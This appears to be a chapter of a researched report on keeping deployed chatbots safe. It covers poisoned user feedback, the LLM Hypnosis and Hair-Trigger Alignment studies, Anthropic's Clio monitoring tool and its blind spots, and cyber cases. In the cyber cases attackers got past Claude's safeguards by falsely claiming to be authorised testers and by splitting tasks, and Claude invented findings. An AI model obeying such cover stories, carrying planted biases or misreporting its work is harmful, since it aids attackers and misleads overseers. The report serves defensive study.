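People who insulted the bot still tended to give a thumbs-up to its better answers. Xu and colleagues paid workers to judge the bot's messages. In ordinary conversations, the workers approved of 92% of the messages that users liked and 85% of those that users had not rated. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 81% and 77%. A company that discarded all feedback from hostile users would therefore lose useful information.

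Users' negative ratings were noisy overall. The paid workers judged that 46% of the messages users had marked as inappropriate and 53% of those marked as nonsensical were good. Some of these users may have been trolling, but the two groups may also have had different standards.

Meta used the ratings to train a reward model that classified the bot's messages as good or bad. When trained on 94,428 ratings from the public, the model matched the workers' unanimous judgments 80.7% of the time. Filtering out users with suspicious records raised this to 82.0%, a much smaller gain than the filters had produced on SafetyMix, where half of the users were trolls. A reward model trained on only 22,928 ratings from paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered public ratings raised this to 89.2%. The public deployment was therefore useful mainly as a source of conversations for paid workers to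 rate.

The reward model labelled the bot's messages from these conversations, and Meta used the results to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Meta trained the model to imitate the good messages. For bad messages, it used a method called Cringe loss, which goes through the message word by word and makes each word less likely than an alternative the model might have chosen. Meta then had the new model write more answers, scored them and trained it on those too. After three rounds, paid workers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Public feedback also improved across 957 conversations, with thumbs-up rising from 2.1% to 3.5% of messages and thumbs-down falling from 1.6% to 1.4%.

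Training BlenderBot 3 to converse better did not by itself make it safer. Meta measured how often a 3-billion-parameter version answered safely in the bot's most adversarial conversations. The original model did so 64.2% of the time, and the one trained on the reward model's labels 59.8%. After studying the failures, the researchers wrote templates for declining a sensitive subject and trained the model to use them in unsafe conversations but not in safe ones. This raised the rate to 99.6% with hardly any loss of conversational quality. The rate may be lower elsewhere, because Meta judged the answers with its own safety classifier, which it had trained on conversations from the same deployment.

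Outsiders can check more of this work than they can for most commercial chatbots. Meta published BlenderBot 3's weights and code. It also published the conversations and ratings that users had agreed to share, after removing personal details.

### Why coordination matters

Companies often assume that many good ratings will outweigh a few bad ones, which is reasonable if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 1,000 people choose between a correct answer A and a wrong answer B. Of these, 700 know the subject and choose A, while 300 click at random. About 150 random clicks go to each answer, so A wins by roughly 850 to 150. Its lead is still about 700 votes, as it would have been without the random clicks.

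If the 300 instead agree to choose B, their votes no longer cancel each other out. A still wins by 700 to 300, but its lead shrinks to 400 votes. In the formula for fitting a reward model, the difference r(A) − r(B) is the natural logarithm of the vote ratio, so it falls from about 1.7 with random clicks to about 0.85 with coordinated ones.

The attackers can do much better by choosing an obscure question. Suppose only 40 other people ask it before the next round of training, and all of them choose A. The 300 attackers outvote them, the difference becomes about −2.0, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. People who click at random would rarely see this question, and those who did would split between the answers.

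The SafetyMix results fit this pattern, since lazy users raised the error rate to 16% while trolls who reversed their labels raised it to 31%. A large enough group of trolls could also defeat the filter, because it treats agreement with the rest of the data as a sign of honesty. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposed a defence based on a method for marking school essays, in which several teachers grade the same essay and a statistical model corrects for strict or lenient teachers.

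Ilagan assigned each message to five users at random from a pool of 50. The model sorted messages into two groups by the pattern of their ratings and estimated how each user tended to label each group. It then assumed that the larger group was the safe one. A user who almost always gives the wrong label is useful because the model can learn to reverse that user's labels. In simulations, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were trolls, as long as they lied consistently. A majority vote failed under those conditions. When that 90% labelled at random instead, the ratings had little pattern, and the method sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

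The random assignment also prevents attackers from choosing which messages to rate. But all the users in these tests were simulated, and Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with Ju's filters. The method needs about 20 ratings per user, and users would have to read messages from one another's conversations. A company would have good reason to hesitate to share those messages after the leak of AI Dungeon's stories.

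### Poisoning a model with ordinary ratings

BlenderBot's trolls mostly wanted to provoke the bot. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with a more specific aim, which was to make a model repeat a false claim to other people. The attacker has an ordinary account and can write prompts and rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't edit the answers or reach the training system. The attacker gets the model to produce the false claim some of the time, then gives those answers a thumbs-up and the others a thumbs-down. If the company trains on this feedback and serves the resulting model to everyone, the effect reaches people who have never seen the attacker's prompts.

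The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They usually trained on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 imitated the attacker's feedback and 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary preferences.

One experiment used a made-up animal called a "wag". When the original model had to choose between two statements about it, it chose the false one 5% of the time. After training on the poisoned feedback, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% with a stronger version of the attack. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. In programming tasks, the poisoned model left out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a company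 that only watched such scores would have missed the damage.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does not counteract them. The same problem arose with the obscure question in the numerical example, where most users were honest but did not weigh in on that question.

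The results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer about the animal or the news instead of choosing between two options. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it made the false claim in 16% of its answers. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do, such as writing insecure code, than to teach it a new fact. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice figures overstate the effect they would notice.

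The training method also mattered. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but KTO's figures for the same invented animal were far higher, at 51% and 65%.

The experiments also don't fully establish that a single user could do this. One person could plausibly submit a few hundred ratings, and the experiments show that this many can change a small model. But the researchers assembled the feedback themselves and did not simulate a company that limits how many ratings it accepts from each account. They used 7-billion-parameter models and at most about 10,000 training examples, and a commercial company may use far larger models and far more feedback.

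Hillel and colleagues do not report any commercial system being altered in this way. They say that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate, and that they contacted major providers. They tested no defences. The filters from SafetyMix might help if all the ratings came from one account, since its record would look unusual. But an attacker could spread the ratings over many accounts, and a filter would struggle to recognise a false claim about something the rest of the data never mentions, as it did with the gaslight trolls. None of the studies covered here tested Ju's filters or Ilagan's method against this attack, so their effectiveness against it is unknown.

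A company also can't identify poisoning from the content of a rating alone, because a sincere thumbs-up can reward a harmful answer, as in the parcel scam. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user gave positive feedback after getting a model to break its safety rules.

### Safety tests of a model that keeps changing

These attacks work through later training, so passing a safety test beforehand doesn't rule them out. How quickly a test goes out of date depends on how the company updates the model. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), today's leading models do not change their weights while they talk to users. Companies update them in separate versions, as Meta did with BlenderBot, which gives people a chance to check for damage before release.

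In continual learning, a model would keep updating its weights as people use it, and this point would disappear. The Oxford article gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with an attack. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually become easier to persuade, without anyone intending to weaken it. Any test done six months earlier would have been run on a model with different weights.

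Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a perfect result on tests of a model's answers doesn't guarantee that the model will still pass them after a small, harmless update. Two models can give identical answers to every question yet respond differently to the same training, because different sets of weights can produce the same output.

Two models that give identical answers can change very differently after the same training step. For example, suppose a tiny model multiplies its input x by two weights, so its output is w₁ × w₂ × x. One copy has weights 1 and 1, and another has weights 10 and 0.1. Both give the same output for any input, so no test of their answers before training could tell them apart. Each copy is then trained for one step on a single example with input 1 and target 2, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. The first copy's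 weights become 1.1 and 1.1, so its output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 1.21. The second copy's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, so its output for the same input rises from 1 to about 11.01.

Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then misbehaved after one training step on harmless data. They had trained these models to have the flaw, so the experiments do not show how often it arises by accident. But the experiments do show that a company has to test the updated model itself rather than rely on the old one's results.

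*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to start. The company keeps a fixed set of requests and records what each version does with them, for example whether it answers, refuses or passes the request to a person. The drift between two versions is the share of requests for which this outcome changes:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. If 30 out of 1,000 outcomes change, D is 3%, and employees can read those 30 cases to judge whether the new version is better. A fixed set will miss new kinds of requests, so *RADE* recommends testing on fresh ones too. The measure also misses changes in the content of an answer. For example, D stays at zero if a poisoned model answers a question about the stock market with false news instead of true news, because the model has still answered.

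Random samples can miss rare failures. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen requests shows a problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a product that handles ten million requests a day, that would be about 30,000 failures. An attacker who targets one obscure subject may cause far fewer. The effect of repeated training is also uncertain, because Ju and colleagues did not study whether labelling errors would build up or correct themselves over several rounds.

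People outside a company also often can't tell which version of a model they are testing. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined public information from nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, and seven published numerical safety results. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it several times. A company can also change a classifier or a system prompt without changing the model's name. Six of the companies restricted benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, in ways that could discourage independent tests.

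## Clio: finding misuse across many conversations

OpenAI prepared for people to use its early API to produce misleading political content, and then had to deal with spam for medical products. A classifier would not have revealed this use, because classifiers detect only the kinds of content that someone has thought to define and label. Employees can find unexpected uses by reading conversations, but AI Dungeon's players objected strongly when Latitude's staff read their stories. A large chatbot also receives millions of messages a day, which is too many for any team to read.

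In December 2024 Anthropic published Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", a tool meant to avoid both problems. It uses Claude to group conversations and describe each group, so that employees can look for unfamiliar patterns without reading the conversations. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### How Clio groups conversations

Suppose the parcel scammer from the earlier example opens 300 accounts and asks for one delivery notice through each. A system that examines accounts one at a time would find nothing, because no single account looks suspicious. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that could group the 300 requests together.

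Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. These answers are called facets. Its instructions limit each answer to two sentences and forbid names, places, phone numbers and other identifying details, so the scammer's request might become "The user asked for a text message about a parcel delivery fee." An ordinary program computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

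Next, an embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, and summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio groups the lists with k-means, a standard algorithm. An analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the data, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its conversations. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The parcel requests would probably end up in the same group even if the scammer had worded each one differently, whereas a search for repeated phrases would miss them.

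A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a name and a short description for each cluster. It uses 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours.

A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 similar clusters at a time, proposes broader headings, removes duplicate headings and assigns each cluster to the one that fits best. It then renames each heading to match its contents. If there are n_base clusters at the bottom, n_top at the top and L levels, the ratio between the size of one level and the level below it is about:

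(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

In a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, each level has about a tenth as many clusters as the one below, so the middle level has about 100. An employee can start at a broad heading, such as writing, and work down to a specific cluster, such as formulaic text for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

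Clio has four privacy measures. The model must leave out private details when it writes the summaries, and again when it writes the cluster descriptions. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, Claude checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

Anthropic applies all four privacy protections when it uses Clio for research. When it looks for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, calls this "a different version of Clio". The published privacy results therefore apply to the research version, not the one that leads to bans.

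### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test whether Clio's clusters reflect what people talk about, Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 topics and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without being given the topics, then matched each group to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

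On a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between topics and partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which may have made both the test conversations and the summaries worse. The lower figure is more relevant to misuse. But the test was easier than the real task in one way, because each harmful topic had about 1,000 conversations on average and real misuse is often much rarer.

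The researchers also checked real conversations by hand. Of 200 summaries, half from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 96% were accurate. The most common mistake was leaving out part of a long conversation about several subjects. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

Claude rated the privacy of text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (contained nothing specific), with a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. About 10% of the raw conversations failed, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the finished cluster descriptions. Claude also correctly judged 98% of a separate set of 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. A model may still miss the same details when it checks a summary as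 when it writes one, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated.

They then ran Clio on a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, sampled at random from one week in October 2024. The largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10% of conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, puts education at more than 7% and business strategy and operations at nearly 6%. The thousands of small clusters included dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the letter r in "strawberry". A separate analysis of about 2.3 million conversations compared languages and found, for example, that elder care came up more often in Japanese and Chinese.

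### From a cluster to a ban

In late September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Website owners ask for keywords for ordinary reasons, and no single conversation broke the usage policy.

A few members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team have permission to read conversations behind a suspicious cluster. Following a lead from Clio, they investigated the accounts and concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce search spam. The usage policy forbids such coordination, and Anthropic removed the whole network. People made that decision, and Anthropic said that it did not use Clio's results for automated enforcement.

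Clio exposed two other schemes in a similar way. In one, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't close an account for a single violation of its rule against such content, but it closed these because they were acting together. In the other, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

Anthropic did not publish how many accounts were in any of these networks, how long they had been active, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. The cases are good evidence that clustering can reveal coordination that isn't visible in single conversations, but they don't show how often it does. Outsiders also cannot check whether any of the bans were mistaken.

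Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. After releasing the version of Claude that could operate a computer, it examined a large sample of conversations in which Claude had used this ability, and refined its safeguards based on the results. Before the 2024 United States elections, Claude picked out conversations related to American politics, and Clio then grouped them. Anthropic had worried about disinformation campaigns and the impersonation of candidates, but most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its policy also prohibited.

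### Errors in existing classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from October and November 2024 and had Claude give each one a concern score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (in need of immediate review). For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. A low score with many flags suggested false positives, and a high score with few flags suggested false negatives.

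The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. This is fairly close agreement, but the square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so the concern scores account for only half of the variation in flag rates. The disagreements were often informative:

| Kind of conversation | Apparent error |
|---|---|
| Advice on a user's own CV or job application | False positive, probably because of the personal details |
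| Programming questions related to security or networks | False positive |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game | False positive |
| Translation of sexually explicit text | False negative |
| "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence | Classifiers flagged only 60% |
| "Unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes | Classifiers flagged only 31% |

A missed flag did not always mean that the user got what they wanted, because Claude may have refused.

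The classifiers apparently made these errors because they reacted to surface features, much as OpenAI's early classifier reacted to the phrase "black women". A CV contains a name, an address and an employment history, which might also appear in a stalker's notes, and a paladin's attack statistics are full of words for weapons and damage. An employee might have dismissed a single flagged CV as a fluke, but a cluster of them points to a systematic fault that the company can correct with new training examples.

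The comparison treats Claude's concern score as the correct answer, but that score also comes from a model. Tamkin and colleagues checked it against human ratings of 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84, which is strong but leaves room for error. If Claude and the classifiers both missed a kind of harm, the cluster would score low on both measures and attract no attention. Anthropic said that Clio helped it reduce these errors, but neither the paper nor the post gives a classifier's error rates before and after a change.

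### What Clio can miss

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In research runs, minimum cluster sizes would remove such a case. Safety runs have no minimum, but a few unusual conversations can still get lost in a larger cluster. Suppose 10 dangerous requests land in a cluster of 1,000. Claude reads 50 random summaries from the cluster before naming it, so it has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 10, and one summary in 50 would hardly affect the name.

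Anthropic keeps the values of k secret because they would help people work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice. This precaution seems sensible, but it also prevents outside researchers from estimating what the system misses.

The descriptions can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) includes a guide to reading clusters that the company wrote for its outside research partners. Clio prompts Claude to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them.

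This bias does little harm when the clusters serve as leads, since an employee reads the conversations before anyone loses an account, but it makes the clusters a poor basis for estimating prevalence. Anthropic advises against using them that way and recommends a classifier with fixed categories instead. It notes that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics although each goes into only one cluster. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. The original paper did not validate Clio's answers to questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state.

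Clio does not cover some business traffic at all. The usage results from 2024 cover only individual consumer accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on part of the traffic from its own API, but excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Clio could not detect misuse of Claude within such an organisation. Tamkin and colleagues recommend using Clio alongside other methods and say that it can't prove the absence of any behaviour.

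### Who checks Anthropic

Anthropic ran all the tests in the 2024 paper itself, although it consulted civil society groups while building the tool. In February 2026 it began a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups were a laboratory at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) said this was probably the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved people delegating consequential work to Claude.

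The outsiders had no access to the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them, and Anthropic's employees reviewed every cluster before sending the results. The employees changed or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study. They kept most of the clusters that described misuse, but removed those that explained how users had got past the safeguards. Anthropic's Safeguards team also receives the aggregated data when such violations appear.

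Without access to the conversations, the researchers found it hard to notice a bad question. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by comparing Claude's answers with the text. But people use Claude for different things than those in WildChat, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude. In the Oxford study, Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

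Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish and $1,000 of Claude credit. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording had survived in the description. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

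Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, dispute that the audit rules out leaks of private information. They recovered private facts from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats in a local copy of Clio, though the share was far lower in large samples. The audit also excluded Anthropic's internal use of Clio, including the most consequential part, the safety runs, in which the company can identify users and close their accounts.

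### Consent to training and monitoring

A company can use the same conversation to study its users in aggregate, to enforce its rules or to train a model. Permission for one use does not necessarily cover the others. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy for permission to do the aggregate analysis, and when it published Clio, it did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default.

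Anthropic changed that default in August 2025. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic had previously trained on consumers' conversations only if they turned the setting on, but the new policy allowed it to do so unless they turned the setting off. Existing users saw a pop-up window, and according to Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, they initially had until 28 September to choose.

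The choice also affects how long Anthropic keeps the data. Anthropic announced that it would keep data for five years for people who allow training and for the existing 30 days for those who don't. The five-year period also applies to feedback about Claude's answers. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic will not use it for future training. But, as Wheeler noted, Anthropic may still process some content from people who have opted out.

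For an outside study by METR, Anthropic sampled use of its programming tool, Claude Code, only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. It described no such condition for the Claude.ai conversations used in the Stanford and Oxford studies.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated whether OpenAI had obtained valid consent to train on users' conversations. They opened the investigation in 2023 and published their findings on 6 May 2026. BetaKit points out that the investigation began well before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge drew attention to when OpenAI tells the police about a user. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began.

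The four offices accepted that training on conversations served a legitimate purpose. The training improved ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI had separated the conversations from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details. But the offices found the mass collection of personal information from public websites too broad.

OpenAI argued that users had given implied consent, but the federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that, even with a legitimate purpose, it should have asked for express consent. OpenAI's filters could not ensure that sensitive information stayed out of the training data, and many users at the time probably didn't realise that a company might train a model on their conversations or have people review them.

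Quebec's regulator, applying a different law, found that OpenAI had adequately informed people with an account or the mobile app, but not those who used the free website without an account. It also found that the settings should have kept conversations out of training by default. This finding concerns only OpenAI, but the same objection seems to apply to any company that offers a chat product in Quebec with training switched on by default.

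OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings but cooperated with the offices. It had already retired both models, replaced the old filter with its own tool for masking names, phone numbers and other personal information, and adopted formal retention schedules. It then made further commitments with deadlines:

- On publication of the findings, it would post an explanation for Canadians that conversations may be reviewed and used for training.
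- Within three months, it would show a similar notice to people who use ChatGPT without signing in, before they write their first message, and advise them not to share sensitive information.
- Within six months, it would make exports of a user's own data easier to read, and report on its controls over old training datasets.
- Until it had met all the commitments, it would send the four offices quarterly reports with supporting evidence.

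The offices disagreed about whether this was enough. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered the case conditionally resolved, partly because the public now knows more about how companies train these models. Quebec's regulator left the issues of consent and retention unresolved. British Columbia and Alberta found that the models still relied on data from public websites, and that OpenAI had not obtained consent to use that data and could not do so. They also found that under their laws, no notice or filter would make up for the lack of consent.

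## Cyber misuse of Claude: from banned accounts to new rules

In 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find networks that were producing search spam, generating sexually explicit role-play and reselling accounts. A year later, it was reporting that criminals and spies had used Claude to break into organisations' computers. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic says that it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers "based on how our models are being used in practice". Readers can partly check this claim against the cyber cases, because Anthropic has published enough dates to compare the timing of the incidents and the changes.

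In the two main cases from 2025, the attackers used Claude Code, a programming agent. It carries out a task in many steps and runs other software as it goes, instead of only answering questions.

### The extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000. In standing instructions, the criminal told Claude that the work was authorised security testing, a cover story much like the parcel scammer's about training office staff.

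Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and worked on another detection method for its standard enforcement. It also gave partners technical indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that help others recognise the same attacker. In a shorter summary released with the report, Anthropic (2025) described the classifier as already developed, so it is unclear whether it was finished.

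Neither account of the scheme explains how Anthropic noticed it or how long the investigation took. The delay matters because, at 17 victims a month, each extra week would have meant about four more victims.

North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities. Anthropic found many of their accounts by following up public reporting and intelligence shared by other organisations. After banning the accounts, it improved its tools for collecting and connecting the known signs of the scheme. It also banned a person who sold ransomware made with Claude's help, and then added ways to detect malware that users upload, modify or generate.

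### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 13 November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it has observed abusing AI. GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

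The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, which suggests that the overall pattern exposed the group. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active by then.

Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It did not publish the number of banned accounts or the classifiers' error rates before or after the change.

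Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. These are good evidence of automation, because a person cannot type several requests a second. But Anthropic could not see how much work the operators did outside Claude, such as building the software that directed it.

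Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Outsiders have little to check this account against. The report contains no technical indicators, so other security teams can't use it to search their own records for the group or to test the attribution to China. Anthropic also corrected its web post about the campaign a day after publishing it. The post had put the peak at thousands of requests per second, which was hundreds of times too high. The group had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

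MITRE ATT&CK's entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* gives much the same account, though it describes the link to China only as "likely". ATT&CK is a widely used catalogue of attackers and their methods. It draws on published reports, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was easier to check because it names the malware that one Russian espionage group used and includes technical indicators. Its attribution agrees with earlier public reporting on the group, and Microsoft had published its own report on one of the group's methods in July 2026.

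### What changed in the usage policy

Anthropic announced a revised usage policy on 15 August 2025, which took effect on 15 September. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reports that the policy added a section titled "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". The section covered finding or exploiting security flaws, creating or distributing malware, and building tools for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or network until it stops working.

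Most of this conduct was already banned. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited unauthorised access to computer systems under the heading of privacy, and malware under fraud. The extortionist and GTG-1002 would have broken the old rules too. A separate section with specific examples makes the rules easier to find and to turn into labelling instructions.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gives reasons for the main changes:

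| Change | Reason that Anthropic gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| New section on attacks against computers and networks | More capable agents, and risks described in its threat report of March 2025 | Observed misuse and new products |
| New guidance on how the policy applies to agents | The same | Observed misuse and new products |
| Narrower limits on political content | Users said that the old ban blocked policy research, civic education and political writing | Complaints about legitimate use |
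| Simpler wording on law enforcement, with no change in what it allows | The exceptions were hard to understand | Clarity |
| Safety requirements for high-risk uses apply only when consumers see the output | More businesses were using Claude | Changing use |

GTG-1002 cannot have prompted the revision, because Anthropic announced the revision a month before it noticed the group. It is less clear whether the extortion case did. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, dates the August threat report to the 27th, twelve days after the announcement. Anthropic may already have known about the case when it wrote the new section, but it cited only the March report. The classifiers that followed the two cases are much more clearly linked to particular incidents than the written rules are.

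Real use also led Anthropic to change its rules on political content, this time by loosening them. The 2024 policy had banned nearly all campaigning and lobbying, including promoting a candidate or a position on an issue. The revised policy bans deceptive or disruptive uses and those that target particular voters. Anthropic cited users' complaints, but the ordinary campaign work it removed in 2024 was also evidence that the ban was too broad.

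### Security testers and people who pretend to be them

Security professionals attack computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find flaws before criminals do. Their requests can look the same as an attacker's. The difference is authorisation, and the only sign of it in the conversation is usually the user's own claim. The extortionist and GTG-1002 both falsely claimed to be authorised.

In August 2025 Anthropic said that it still supported work such as finding flaws with the owner's consent. The *Usage Policy* in force in December 2026 makes this explicit. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded its effective date as 12 November 2026. The title of the policy's cyber section now ends with "Without Authorization", and the section exempts lawful research and testing on systems that users own or have permission to test, or that fall within an authorised bug bounty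 programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

A classifier can block an authorised tester despite a written exemption, so the policy refers to a Cyber Verification Program, through which users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. The application lets Anthropic check who a user is, so Claude does not have to rely on the user's word in a conversation. Under the policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and possible penalties include warnings. These changes should help with mistakes like those Clio exposed in 2024, when Anthropic's classifiers flagged harmless programming questions about security. The policy does not give the number of applicants or rejections.

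Anthropic can also verify the identity of individual users. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that from 8 July 2026 the company could ask them for biometric data and government identification. Anthropic did not specify when it would ask, and the change did not apply to business subscriptions.

Identity checks do little against an attacker who uses someone else's access. In 2026 Anthropic described criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The policy forbids this, but the account belonged to a victim of the theft. If Anthropic had verified that victim as a security firm, the thieves might have gained the adjusted safeguards.

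### Learning from a few attacks

After each case, Anthropic tried to use the few attacks it had observed to defend against later ones. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this idea on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. The researchers assumed that some jailbreaks will always succeed. A company would therefore look for new ones and quickly block others like them, rather than try to prevent every one in advance.

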